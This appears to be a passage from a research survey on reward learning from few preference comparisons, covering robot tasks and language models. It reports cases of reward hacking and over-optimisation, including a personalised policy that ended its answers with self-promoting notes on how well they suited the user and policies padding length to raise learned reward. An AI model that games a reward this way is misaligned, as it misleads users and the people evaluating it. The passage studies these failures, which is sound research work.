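The zero false-positive rate offers limited reassurance because the search selected the wording on the same clips, all of which came from successful demonstrations. The clips include unfinished attempts but none of the odd failures that a policy may discover. One description that the method found for closing a box covered only whether the robot had lifted the box off the table and whether a green dot was visible on top, with no mention of the lid. This description fits the demonstrations well enough but leaves out the task, much as rewarding low values of x did in Feeding. The policy still succeeded about as often as with other wordings, perhaps because it had also learned from the demonstrations directly.

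Reward shaping, which adds rewards for partial progress, can remove another kind of loophole. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, use five demonstrations to write a program φ that estimates progress from the robot's situation s. (Their method is also named FLORA but has nothing to do with low-rank adaptation.) At each step, the robot receives the success reward R plus the change in estimated progress:

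R + γ φ(next s) − φ(s)

Here γ, which is at most 1, discounts later rewards. If it is 1, hovering near the target earns nothing extra, and moving back and forth earns nothing overall. The best policy is then the same as under R alone. This protects against errors in φ but not in R, so if R comes from a model with false positives, the best policy may still be to trigger them.

### When held-out accuracy predicts success

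Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models led to better policies. They compared several versions of a reward model, from barely trained to fully trained, on three simulated tasks. Accuracy on held-out videos correlated with the policy's final success (correlation of 0.83). Tien and colleagues, by contrast, found no strong relationship between reward model accuracy and policy success.

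Two differences between the experiments probably explain the disagreement. Lee and colleagues included some poor reward models, which accuracy easily distinguishes from decent ones. Tien and colleagues compared reward models that were nearly all accurate, so the remaining differences in accuracy revealed little about how the models would score unfamiliar behaviour. The policies also had different amounts of freedom. Lee and colleagues started with a policy that imitated demonstrations and adjusted only the random input from which it generates actions, which tends to keep it near familiar behaviour. Tien and colleagues trained policies from scratch, with nothing to stop an arm from spinning.

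Accuracy can also fail to carry over to new settings. Gumbsch and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model to train policies on simulated Meta-World tasks, and the policies learned nothing useful. Rescaling the model's scores or reducing them to yes or no did not help. They suspect that a model fine-tuned on videos of real robots transfers poorly to simulation.

The choice of test data matters for the same reason. Most large collections of robot videos show successful attempts, so Lee and colleagues created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions that the robot had not followed. They trained a smaller, 4-billion-parameter reward model with and without these artificial failures. On videos from RoboArena, which already included real failures, the two versions had almost identical average errors, at 0.81 and 0.80. Across the full benchmark, which covers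 many more robots and settings, the error was 0.85 with the artificial failures and 1.45 without.

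## Evidence from language models

No simulator can score a language model's answers, so researchers who want to know the true reward must either pay people to judge the optimised answers or use a large reward model in place of human judges. Of the two best-known measurements of over-optimisation, one used human judges and the other used a large reward model. Both used far more labels than few-shot adaptation does.

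### Summaries judged by people

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one reward model, varying the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 produced policies 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the reference policy, and one policy reached 250 nats. As the distance from the reference policy grew, the summaries first improved and then got worse.

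This reward model was trained on about 47,000 labels, so over-optimisation can happen even when data is not scarce. A later version was trained on about 65,000, and a policy optimised against it ended 18 nats from the reference policy. Labellers still preferred that policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time.

The researchers also found that the reward model was biased towards longer summaries, which a policy could exploit. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit lengthened the summary, the reward model preferred it 89% of the time, about as often as other people did. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred it 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only about 65% of the time. The policies learned to write longer summaries, and length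 accounted for about five points of their lead over the human-written ones.

ROUGE is a standard formula that scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a reference summary, which makes it a cruder proxy for quality than a reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a policy trained with human feedback. On the latter summaries, the reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

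### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to fit smaller reward models, or proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

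Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Two formulas describe the average gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

A larger α means a bigger gain from optimisation, and a larger β means the gain runs out sooner. Both values depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial, not by derivation. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite.

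The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This gives d = α/(2β) and a gain of α²/(4β). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats:

| n (approximate) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

With best-of-n, six samples achieve three-quarters of the largest possible gain, so stopping early sacrifices little of the gain. Going far past the peak takes an enormous number of samples, which protects developers who use this method. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection. Without a penalty, its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly doubles d, the square root of the divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

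If a worse reward model doubles β to 0.5, the peak moves from 4 nats to 1 and the largest gain halves to 0.5. The gain at 4 nats, previously the best place to stop, falls to zero. A developer who reuses a stopping point from a well-labelled reward model could therefore lose the entire benefit of training.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β and higher peaks. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. More labels also led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. However, α and β did not follow a clean formula as the number of labels changed, so a developer can't use the curves to decide where to stop optimising with a given number of labels.

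A divergence limit in nats also does not carry over from one method to the other. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against learned reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

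These curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are much less regular. The table shows the answers that best-of-n selected for one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| n | Subject of the selected answer | Learned reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
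| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado answer is a clear case of a bad response with a high learned reward. But the gold reward model is also flawed, since it scores the pothole higher than the correct answer, a sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

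### Whether the 2,000-label threshold carries over

Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance, which corresponds to a loss of 0.693, and optimising against them achieved little. Gao and colleagues checked whether the proxies simply needed more training steps:

| Training data | Average loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, seen once | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, seen four times | 0.684 |
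| 8,000 comparisons, seen once | 0.655 |

A model that always gave its choice a 56% chance, and was right that often, would have a loss of 0.686. The same kind of model would have to be right 64% of the time to have a loss of 0.655. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold reward, but using 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

A proxy this poor is less dangerous than reward misidentification, because held-out comparisons expose it before anyone trains a policy.

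There is good reason to doubt that the figure of 2,000 applies to few-shot adaptation. The proxies started as language models with no preference training, so they had to learn from the comparisons what makes one answer better than another. An adapted reward model has already learned much of this. Gao and colleagues also found it odd that larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer labels. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and they thought it might be specific to their set-up.

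In a more relevant comparison, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a separate reward model to each simulated user, starting from a language model with half a billion parameters. This took more than 500 comparisons per user to reach full performance. Their method, which mixes reward functions learned from other users, needed about one twenty-fifth as many. They used the adapted rewards to choose responses, which a language model playing the user then judged. With 5, 10 and 20 answers from the user, the chosen responses beat the initial model's 77%, 83% and 85% of the time.

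A handful of labels can therefore be useful when the reward model starts from other people's preferences. But the simulated users' preferences were easy to learn, since each user had only two traits, such as liking short and formal answers. The researchers also did not vary the strength of the optimisation, so the experiment doesn't show how far a policy can be optimised against the adapted reward before that reward becomes misleading.

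The most direct update of Gao and colleagues' experiment is the 2026 study by Aouad and colleagues. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained ten 0.6-billion-parameter proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy for n up to 8,192. A straight line in √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M and only 57% for a line in M.

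This result is evidence against a sharp threshold at 2,000 comparisons. The proxies were evenly spaced in √log M, so about three of the ten had 2,000 comparisons or fewer. If the peak had stayed level across those three and then risen in a straight line, the fit would have accounted for only about 96% of the variation. The evidence is weaker for the largest proxies, where the fit accounted for 97%.

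The study provides little evidence about adaptation, however, because its proxies also started without preference training. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons from only two prompts, and the researchers processed them as a single batch, so the proxy trained on it received just one update. They also used the gold reward to find the best n for each proxy, which a developer with only a learned reward can't do. The peaks therefore show what is possible with perfect stopping. The study included no human labels or policy training.

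Too few prompts can cause problems, as can too few labels. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes policies trained with rewards from an AI judge. When policies were trained on only a random 20% of the training data, the reward on that data rose faster. On held-out data, the reward rose more slowly after an initial period, and the answers were less accurate than with the full set. This experiment varied the data used to train the policy, not the labels used to fit a reward model, but someone adapting a model to one person may well have few prompts and few labels.

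### A policy that advertised its personalisation

The clearest example of exploitation in personalised language models comes from Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy receives a question and a written profile of the user, and has to tailor its answer to that user. To get training data, they had five language models answer each question and asked GPT-4o to score the answers from 1 to 5. They kept pairs whose scores differed by more than 2, about 18,000 samples in total. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to such pairs and used reinforcement learning to train the policy against it.

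The policy learned to end its answers with a short note about how well they suited the user. In one example, a user asks for hotel restaurants with a technological atmosphere and light meals near a robotics exhibition in Shanghai. The answer addresses the user by name, mentions her Tesla and compares the restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of the servo motors she works with. It ends by stating that it has fully considered her professional background, diet and accommodation habits. The note raised the learned reward considerably but improved the answer little.

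A likely explanation is that well-tailored answers in the training pairs mentioned the user's traits more often than poorly tailored ones did. Mentioning traits would then have predicted the label well, but a policy can mention traits without tailoring its answers to them, just as the simulated Reacher arm could spin without reaching its target.

Zhu, Tao and colleagues replaced the reward model with a generative one, which writes a critique of each answer before scoring it. It scores helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness separately, and these count for 35%, 40% and 25% of the reward. In a further version, the policy also revised some of its answers in response to the critiques and trained on both the original and revised answers. All three versions learned from the same number of answers per question. GPT-4.1 then compared the final policies' answers with GPT-4o's, with a statistical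 adjustment to remove the effect of length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against GPT-4o | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 51.8% | 995 |
| Generative | 59.5% | 409 |
| Generative, with revised answers | 64.1% | 447 |

The Bradley–Terry policy wrote answers more than twice as long as the others and won less often. Yet the two kinds of reward model had similar accuracy on a benchmark of personalised answers. With 14 billion parameters, the generative model was right 80.6% of the time and the Bradley–Terry model 78.7%. With 7 billion, the figures were 77.5% and 77.6%. As in the robot experiments, reward models with similar accuracy on fixed pairs led to quite different results from optimisation.

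The improvement may come from the different training labels rather than from writing critiques. The generative model learned from a second round of labels, in which GPT-4o-mini scored naturalness separately and marked down robotic or wordy answers, while the Bradley–Terry model learned only from overall preferences. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the new scores would have made a fairer comparison.

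The results also do not show over-optimisation in the strict sense, because the smaller policy improved even as it exploited the reward. Reinforcement learning against the Bradley–Terry reward raised its win rate from 38.5% to about 53%. A developer who looked only at the win rate could easily have missed the exploitation, especially as the researchers say that the notes could also fool the AI judge. Three human experts agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1, about as often as they agreed with each other, but they were not the users described in the profiles.

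The experiment used thousands of pairs and written profiles instead of a user's own comparisons, so it was not few-shot. Few-shot adaptation could still have the same fault. The new comparisons could correct it only if they included pairs in which a plain answer suits the user better than a conspicuously personalised one, and a set of 20 may well contain none.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists other common exploits that are just as superficial: length, markdown formatting and emojis. It attributes the problem to reward models that stay fixed while the policy changes. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduces PreferenceHack, a benchmark that tests for such biases directly. It has six sets of comparisons, each with 80 examples for adapting a reward model and 920 for testing it. The benchmark can show whether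 a few-shot reward model has a known bias, but not whether or how a policy would exploit it, and it can't detect biases it doesn't include.

### When the user is the judge

The best test of a personalised reward is to optimise against it and ask the same person whether the results are better. Shenfeld and colleagues came close to this with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses. The first 15 choices determined the volunteer's reward function and the other 15 tested it, though the volunteers did not know this. Each test pair contained GPT-4o's standard response and a version chosen for that volunteer.

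The volunteers preferred the personalised response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Some chose it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. This is good evidence that 15 comparisons can improve a model's answers for the person who gave them. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also tested randomly chosen revisions, because some of the gain may come from revising the answer rather than from personalising it.

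The study could hardly have produced over-optimisation. GPT-4o wrote a pool of revised answers, each in a randomly chosen style, and the learned reward only picked one of them. Every candidate was a short, competent paragraph, so the worst a badly wrong reward could do was select an unsuitable style. Reinforcement learning would have let the policy move towards answers that GPT-4o would almost never write.

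Two other studies with real users have similar limits. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, participants made 10 comparisons of answers to questions about food, or 20 comparisons of images. The method then selected from a fixed set of 20 answers or 40 images, and its advantage with simulated users carried over to real ones. By the best-of-n formula, selecting from 20 candidates is only 2.0 nats of optimisation, and selecting from 40 is only 2.7.

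*FSPO* (2025) describes a human study of few-shot preference optimisation, which trains the policy without a separate reward model. Participants chose between responses according to their own preferences. The researchers instructed the unpersonalised model to write about 250 words, to match the average length of the personalised responses. This made the comparison fairer, but participants could not show whether they would have preferred shorter responses.

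None of these three studies trained policies at increasing optimisation strengths against one person's learned reward and then asked that person to judge each policy. They therefore can't show how strongly a policy can be optimised against a reward learned from 10 or 20 labels before over-optimisation begins. An experiment that tested five strengths with 50 judgements each would need 250 answers from every participant, more than ten times as many as the adaptation itself, and each win rate would still have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

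## Choosing which comparisons to collect, and when

A thousand recorded robot attempts make 499,500 possible pairs, but a person may be willing to judge only a hundred of them. The developer has to decide which pairs to show and how many comparisons to save for behaviour the policy has not produced yet.

### Random, uncertain and decisive pairs

The simplest rule is to draw pairs at random. Ideally, a developer would choose the comparison whose answer is expected to improve the policy most. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) points out that nobody can compute the expected improvement, because that means averaging over everything the retrained policy might do, so researchers use simpler criteria. In the table, P is the predicted probability that the person prefers A to B, and V₁ and V₂ are two estimates of how much reward each behaviour leads to.

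| Rule | Pair it selects |
|---|---|
| Random | Any pair, with equal probability |
| Entropy | Largest −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P) |
| Disagreement | Largest standard deviation of P across several reward models |
| Value difference | Largest gap between V₁(A) − V₁(B) and V₂(A) − V₂(B) |

Entropy is highest when P is 50%, but a prediction of 50% can mean two things. If three reward models all predict 50%, A and B may be equally good. If they predict 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but at least two of the models are wrong and an answer would help show which. The disagreement rule separates the two cases because the standard deviation of the predictions is 0 in the first and 33 percentage points in the second. The rule needs an ensemble, a set of reward models fitted separately to the same labels.

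Choosing comparisons on which the reward models disagree can still waste questions. Yang and colleagues show this with a robot that has four possible first actions. Two of them end the task at once, with an uncertain reward between −1 and 1. The other two earn exactly 0 but lead to a situation with a high return, say 5. The reward models disagree only about the first two actions, so the rule asks the person to compare those, but the answer is useless because the best policy takes neither.

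The value-difference rule selects pairs that could change the choice of policy. Suppose V₁ is 8 for behaviour A and 3 for behaviour B, while V₂ is 4 for A and 6 for B. A is ahead by 5 under V₁, and B is ahead by 2 under V₂, so the pair scores 7, and either answer contradicts one of the estimates. If V₂ were 4 for A and −1 for B, the estimates would still differ by 4 on each behaviour, but A would be ahead by 5 under both, so the pair would score 0.

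*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes a similar rule for language models, with a setting α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the rule pairs strong candidate responses with each other, which refines the ranking near the top. At α = 0, it picks the pair whose predicted win probability is most uncertain, wherever those responses rank.

### Ten comparisons per task

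OPRIDE, the method of Yang and colleagues, applies the value-difference rule to recorded behaviour. For each Meta-World task they recorded 1,000 attempts and stored no rewards. Fifty came from a scripted expert with added noise, and 950 from a version of it that took a random action 80% of the time. OPRIDE then works as follows:

1. Fit two reward models to the answers so far.
2. For each reward model, fit a value function, which estimates the total reward that a policy can still collect from a given situation.
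3. Sample 1,000 segments of 50 steps and ask about the pair with the largest value difference.
4. Repeat until there are ten answers.
5. Label every recorded step with the average of the two learned rewards, and train a policy on the recordings.

The last step includes a safeguard against errors in the reward. The value of a step is normally its reward plus the value of the next situation multiplied by a discount factor of 0.99. In each batch of training data, OPRIDE finds the 30% of steps on which the value estimates vary most and lowers their discount factor to 0.7. If the next situation has an estimated value of 10, an uncertain step gets credit for 7 of that instead of 9.9, so the policy has less reason to pursue rewards that come after it. This is a form of pessimism, but it requires positive rewards, because a smaller factor would make negative future rewards look better. Yang and colleagues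 assume rewards between 0 and 1.

Each method received ten comparisons per task, and the same offline algorithm trained all the policies. The scores are averages over five seeds, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert.

| Method | Ten Meta-World tasks | Six AntMaze navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OPRIDE | 65.3 | 56.8 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning | 57.0 | 52.8 |
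| Preference Transformer | 31.4 | 50.4 |
| OPRL (selects by disagreement) | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Preference Transformer with penalised rewards | 25.0 | 51.7 |

The ten individual OPRIDE scores average 67.3, so the first column may slightly understate its lead. OPRIDE had the highest score on 18 of the full set of 24 Meta-World tasks. Its lead on AntMaze is much smaller.

Yang and colleagues also tested the parts separately on seven tasks. The last column is the plain average of their seven scores.

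| Version | Sweep | Peg insertion | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (Preference Transformer) | 8.0 | 16.8 | 45.8 |
| Discount rule, random pairs | 28.7 | 13.8 | 58.1 |
| Discount rule, pairs chosen by disagreement | 18.2 | 9.7 | 56.8 |
| Discount rule, pairs chosen by value difference | 78.5 | 79.0 | 83.5 |

Choosing pairs by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. The comparison did not include value-difference pairs without the discount rule, but raising the reduced discount factor from 0.7 to 0.95, almost the normal value, comes close to removing the rule. On four of the seven tasks, this cut the average score from 84.7 to 71.0. Random pairs with the full discount rule averaged 70.2 on the same tasks, and the baseline averaged 53.4. Pair selection and the discount rule therefore seem to matter about equally on these tasks.

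Of the values Yang and colleagues tried, 0.7 and 30% scored best on all four tasks. A developer with ten labels and no true reward function could not compare settings this way, and would probably do somewhat worse.

### The zero-reward control

A good score after offline training does not prove that the labels helped. Offline algorithms keep a policy close to the recorded actions, so a policy can do reasonably well even if the reward is meaningless. Yang and colleagues checked this by training policies with a reward of zero at every step.

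| Task | Zero reward | Preference Transformer, 10 labels | OPRIDE, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 16.7 | 59.1 |
| Push past a wall | 81.9 | 74.8 | 102.2 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 6.0 | 26.6 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 8.0 | 78.5 |
| Coffee push | 7.6 | 1.3 | 59.4 |

The ten labels clearly helped OPRIDE on sweep and coffee push but added almost nothing to its score on push. The baseline did worse than a reward of zero on six of the seven tasks, so a reward model fitted to ten comparisons can easily do more harm than good. In the sweep ablation, the discount rule with random pairs scored 28.7, about the same as a reward of zero, so it may only have undone the damage from a bad reward.

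In a separate test, Yang and colleagues report a score of 1.2 on push for behaviour cloning, which is plain imitation of the recordings. This is hard to reconcile with this account, because training with zero reward should amount to much the same thing. They do not explain why the scores differ.

A few more labels would often be worth collecting. Going from 10 to 30 labels raised the score on hammer from 50.3 to 79.1 and on push from 50.9 to 82.7 (in a separate set of runs). Another 70 labels added less than two points on either task. On coffee push, the score with 100 labels was barely higher than with 10.

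OPRIDE also worked with human judgements, though with more than ten comparisons. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game for five Atari games, and OPRIDE scored highest on all five. In Breakout it averaged 257 points, compared with 154 for the next best method.

### Pairs that people can tell apart

A simulator can rank two segments that differ by only a millimetre, which is too little for a person to judge. When Hejna and Sadigh switched from simulated to human labels, they found that pairs chosen by disagreement often looked identical because the robot's joint positions differed only slightly.

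Pairs that the person labelling them can barely tell apart provide little information, however uncertain the reward model is. Suppose the reward models are evenly split over which response in a pair is better. A perfectly reliable answer from the person provides one bit of information, an answer that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, and one that is right 60% of the time provides only 0.03. One answer at 90% reliability therefore provides as much information as about 18 at 60%, and the less reliable answers also put more wrong labels into a small dataset.

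Hejna and Sadigh made two changes, letting users skip a pair and asking more random questions. Random questions made up the first half of the human budget on the Meta-World tasks, and the first session was random in all their experiments. A skipped pair still counted towards the budget because it had taken up the person's attention. A skip leaves the reward model unchanged, whereas a tie pushes the two learned rewards together, which is wrong if the clips differ in an important way that the person couldn't see.

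The extra random questions may have done little harm. In simulation, choosing questions by disagreement clearly beat choosing them at random for opening a drawer, but made no difference on some other tasks. Pre-training the reward model also made the questions easier to answer, because it led the robot to handle objects sooner. Near the end of training on window closing, the user was comparing a closed window with an open one, whereas under PEBBLE the user was comparing two arm positions that were hard to tell apart.

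Two methods from 2025 look for distinguishable pairs directly. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, first measure how much the robot's hand moves. They estimate how densely its positions cluster within each segment, then compute

motion score = 1 / (total density in segment A + total density in segment B)

A hand that stays in one place has a high density and therefore a low score. They keep the 30% of pairs with the highest scores, then find the main line of movement in each segment and choose the pairs in which these lines differ most. The person might then compare a reach towards the door with a lift. The standard method for finding the main line, principal component analysis, does not determine which way the hand moved along it, so two identical movements can come out as opposites.

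With 250 to 1,000 simulated labels per task, the better version of SENIOR succeeded in 97% of attempts across six Meta-World tasks, compared with 70% for the best rival and 53% for PEBBLE. On a real robot arm, SENIOR opened a box in 90% of 20 attempts, compared with 55% for the best rival. SENIOR also rewards the robot for exploring situations like those that people preferred, so choosing better pairs to compare accounts for only part of the gain. The results also don't show that people find these pairs easier to compare, because the simulated labeller made no mistakes in the main experiments.

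Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, tested that point with a labeller that answers at random when two segments have similar true returns. They train three policies and build comparisons from the behaviour of all three. One policy simply maximises the learned reward. The others maximise

learned reward + λ log q

where q is the probability, according to a separate classifier, that this policy and not another produced the situation. The bonus rewards a policy for being recognisably different. It applies only while the policy earns at least 90% of the first policy's learned reward, so variety does not come at the price of poor behaviour.

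When the labeller made no errors, PB² did about as well as QPA, a method in which the labeller compares random pairs from the latest policy's behaviour. When the labeller guessed on pairs whose returns differed by less than 10%, PB² scored about 750 on a walking task and QPA about 400. The results with very few labels were mixed. In a navigation task, PB² was well ahead with four comparisons but slightly behind QPA with ten. In a maze, it had the lowest score of five methods with eight comparisons and the highest with 20.

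Driss and colleagues also gave each policy its own reward model from an ensemble and removed the bonus. This version behaved much like QPA, which uses no measure of uncertainty. The ensemble's members were too similar to produce different behaviour, which may be one reason selecting by disagreement so often fails to beat random selection.

### Saving questions for later behaviour

OPRIDE can collect all its comparisons before it trains a policy, because offline training keeps the policy near behaviour already in the recordings. A policy that learns by acting can start to behave in ways that earlier data doesn't cover. If the developer has used up the comparison budget by then, the reward model has learned only from early attempts. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent played endless rallies for this reason.

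PEBBLE collects comparisons throughout training. A new policy acts almost at random, which people find hard to judge, so the robot first explores without a task. It earns a reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already visited. Training then alternates between collecting a batch of comparisons and letting the robot practise. Hejna and Sadigh skipped the exploration phase because it made little difference on robot-arm tasks, although it helps with walking and running.

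Changing the reward during training creates a problem for algorithms that learn from stored experience. They keep past steps in a replay buffer, each stored with the reward it had when the robot took it. If the first reward model gave 0.8 to leaning on a drawer and later answers lower that to 0.1, the buffer still contains thousands of steps marked 0.8, and the policy keeps learning from them that leaning is good.

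Christiano and colleagues avoided training on outdated rewards by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but these need far more interaction with the environment. Lee and colleagues instead recompute the reward of every step in PEBBLE's buffer each time they update the reward model, so the old experience reflects the person's latest answers without requiring more of them. Hejna and Sadigh get the same effect by computing rewards only when the algorithm draws a batch from the buffer. Neither approach can correct an error that the new reward model still makes.

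Spreading out the questions takes more of the person's time. In Hejna and Sadigh's experiment, the user answered 6 to 10 questions per session, with 10,000 to 20,000 training steps between sessions. The user took about 22 minutes to answer 36 questions and about an hour to answer 100, although they were training four policies at once.

### Repeated rounds with language models

Developers of language models can repeat the cycle of labelling, fitting and optimising. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this cycle in a simulation. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 1,000 prompts. The learned reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. The KL penalty was very weak, so the policies could over-optimise freely.

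After one round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the reference policy, and it fell below zero. After four rounds that started each time from the reference policy, it stayed positive even at such distances. The results depended on how Wolf and colleagues carried information from one round to the next:

| Choice | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All rounds together; latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds together worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
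| Reward model | Latest; average of all rounds' models; lowest score from any of them; averaged weights | No clear gain over the latest with small models; combining helped more with larger ones |
| Policy's starting point | Reference policy; last round's policy; a blend of old and new weights | The reference policy was the most reliable |

The policy each round starts from matters because a policy that has over-optimised is hard to repair. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had improved. Blending the weights gave steady progress on average but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting discards the earlier optimisation, but the reward model is still trained on the comparisons collected in earlier rounds.

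Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds. The gap between learned and gold reward narrowed each time, but some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round under every design. The two rewards still diverged at large distances from the reference policy.

This is good evidence for keeping old comparisons. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so the number of labels probably mattered more than the mix. Training on 200 labels takes very little compute, though Wolf and colleagues worry about the compute needed as the dataset grows. The study is weaker evidence for spreading a fixed number of labels over several rounds, because four rounds used four times as many labels as one, and no run collected the same total at the start.

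When new labels are unavailable, the reward model may still be adapted to the policy's new responses. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* that their reward model gave nearly the same score to different responses as training went on. Their method, MetaRM, takes a trial step that spreads out the scores of the latest responses. It then measures the loss on the original comparisons using the trial weights, and uses the result to update the weights from before the trial step. This gives more influence to original comparisons that also help separate the new responses.

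Human judges compared the resulting policies with the model as it was before reinforcement learning. On harmlessness prompts, the policy won 48%, 63%, 72% and 68% of comparisons after rounds one to four. On summaries, the win rate peaked at 77% in round four and fell to 69% in round five. The eventual decline is unsurprising, since spreading scores apart does not correct their order, and the method adds no new information about what people want. Dou and colleagues also started from large datasets, with 161,000 comparisons for dialogue, so the method would probably help far less with only 50 old labels.

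### An illustrative schedule for 200 labels

The following schedule is an illustration, and no study has tested it. It assumes one person, an adapted reward model, and a policy that can produce new behaviour as it trains.

| When | Labels | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | 40 | Random pairs from varied existing behaviour |
| After training run 1 | 40 | 15 random, 10 informative, 15 high-scoring |
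| After training run 2 | 40 | The same mix, from the new policy |
| After training run 3 | 40 | The same mix, from the new policy |
| After training run 4 | 40 | Random pairs, kept for testing and never used to fit the reward |

The first batch is random because the reward model can't yet predict well which pairs would be useful. In later batches, the developer chooses the informative pairs by the value-difference rule, or by disagreement if there are no value estimates, and drops any that look alike. For each high-scoring pair, the developer takes one of the latest policy's behaviours with the highest learned reward and pairs it with an ordinary behaviour from the reference policy. If the person keeps choosing the ordinary behaviour, the policy has started to exploit the learned reward.

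Random pairs alone could miss a fault that the reward model overrates. If each of 40 pairs contains one randomly chosen attempt by the latest policy, a fault that occurs in one attempt in ten will almost certainly appear, but a fault that occurs in one in fifty has only a 55% chance of appearing. Looking at the highest-scoring attempts improves the odds, because attempts with the overrated fault should be among them.

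After each batch, the developer refits the reward model from its pre-trained weights, using all the training labels so far. A language model then restarts training from the reference policy. Relearning everything is usually impractical for a robot, so it keeps its policy and stored experience, and the developer recomputes the rewards. Judging 200 comparisons of short clips takes 10 to 17 minutes at three to five seconds per answer, though the person has to come back four times.

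Offline training needs a different plan because no new behaviour appears between runs. The developer could ask about 30 questions one at a time, refitting the reward model after each answer, and then train the policy once alongside a control trained with zero reward. If the policy does no better than the control, the developer can use some of the remaining labels for more questions.

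## Reducing and measuring error in the reward model

Once a person has answered the comparisons, the developer can reduce the reward model's error by fitting the model more carefully, and can also estimate where the error is likely to be large and give the policy less reward there. Most methods for either come from research with thousands of labels, so the number of labels used in each test matters.

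### Fitting without chasing every label

Fitting to convergence means training on the same labels repeatedly until the loss stops falling. With few labels, this can let a single wrong label decide a ranking, as in the three-option example. Overfitting happens with larger datasets too. While building InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI researchers noticed that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can rise after one pass through the data. Stopping after a pass or two limits this overfitting, but the model may not fully learn the true reward, even on well-tested pairs.

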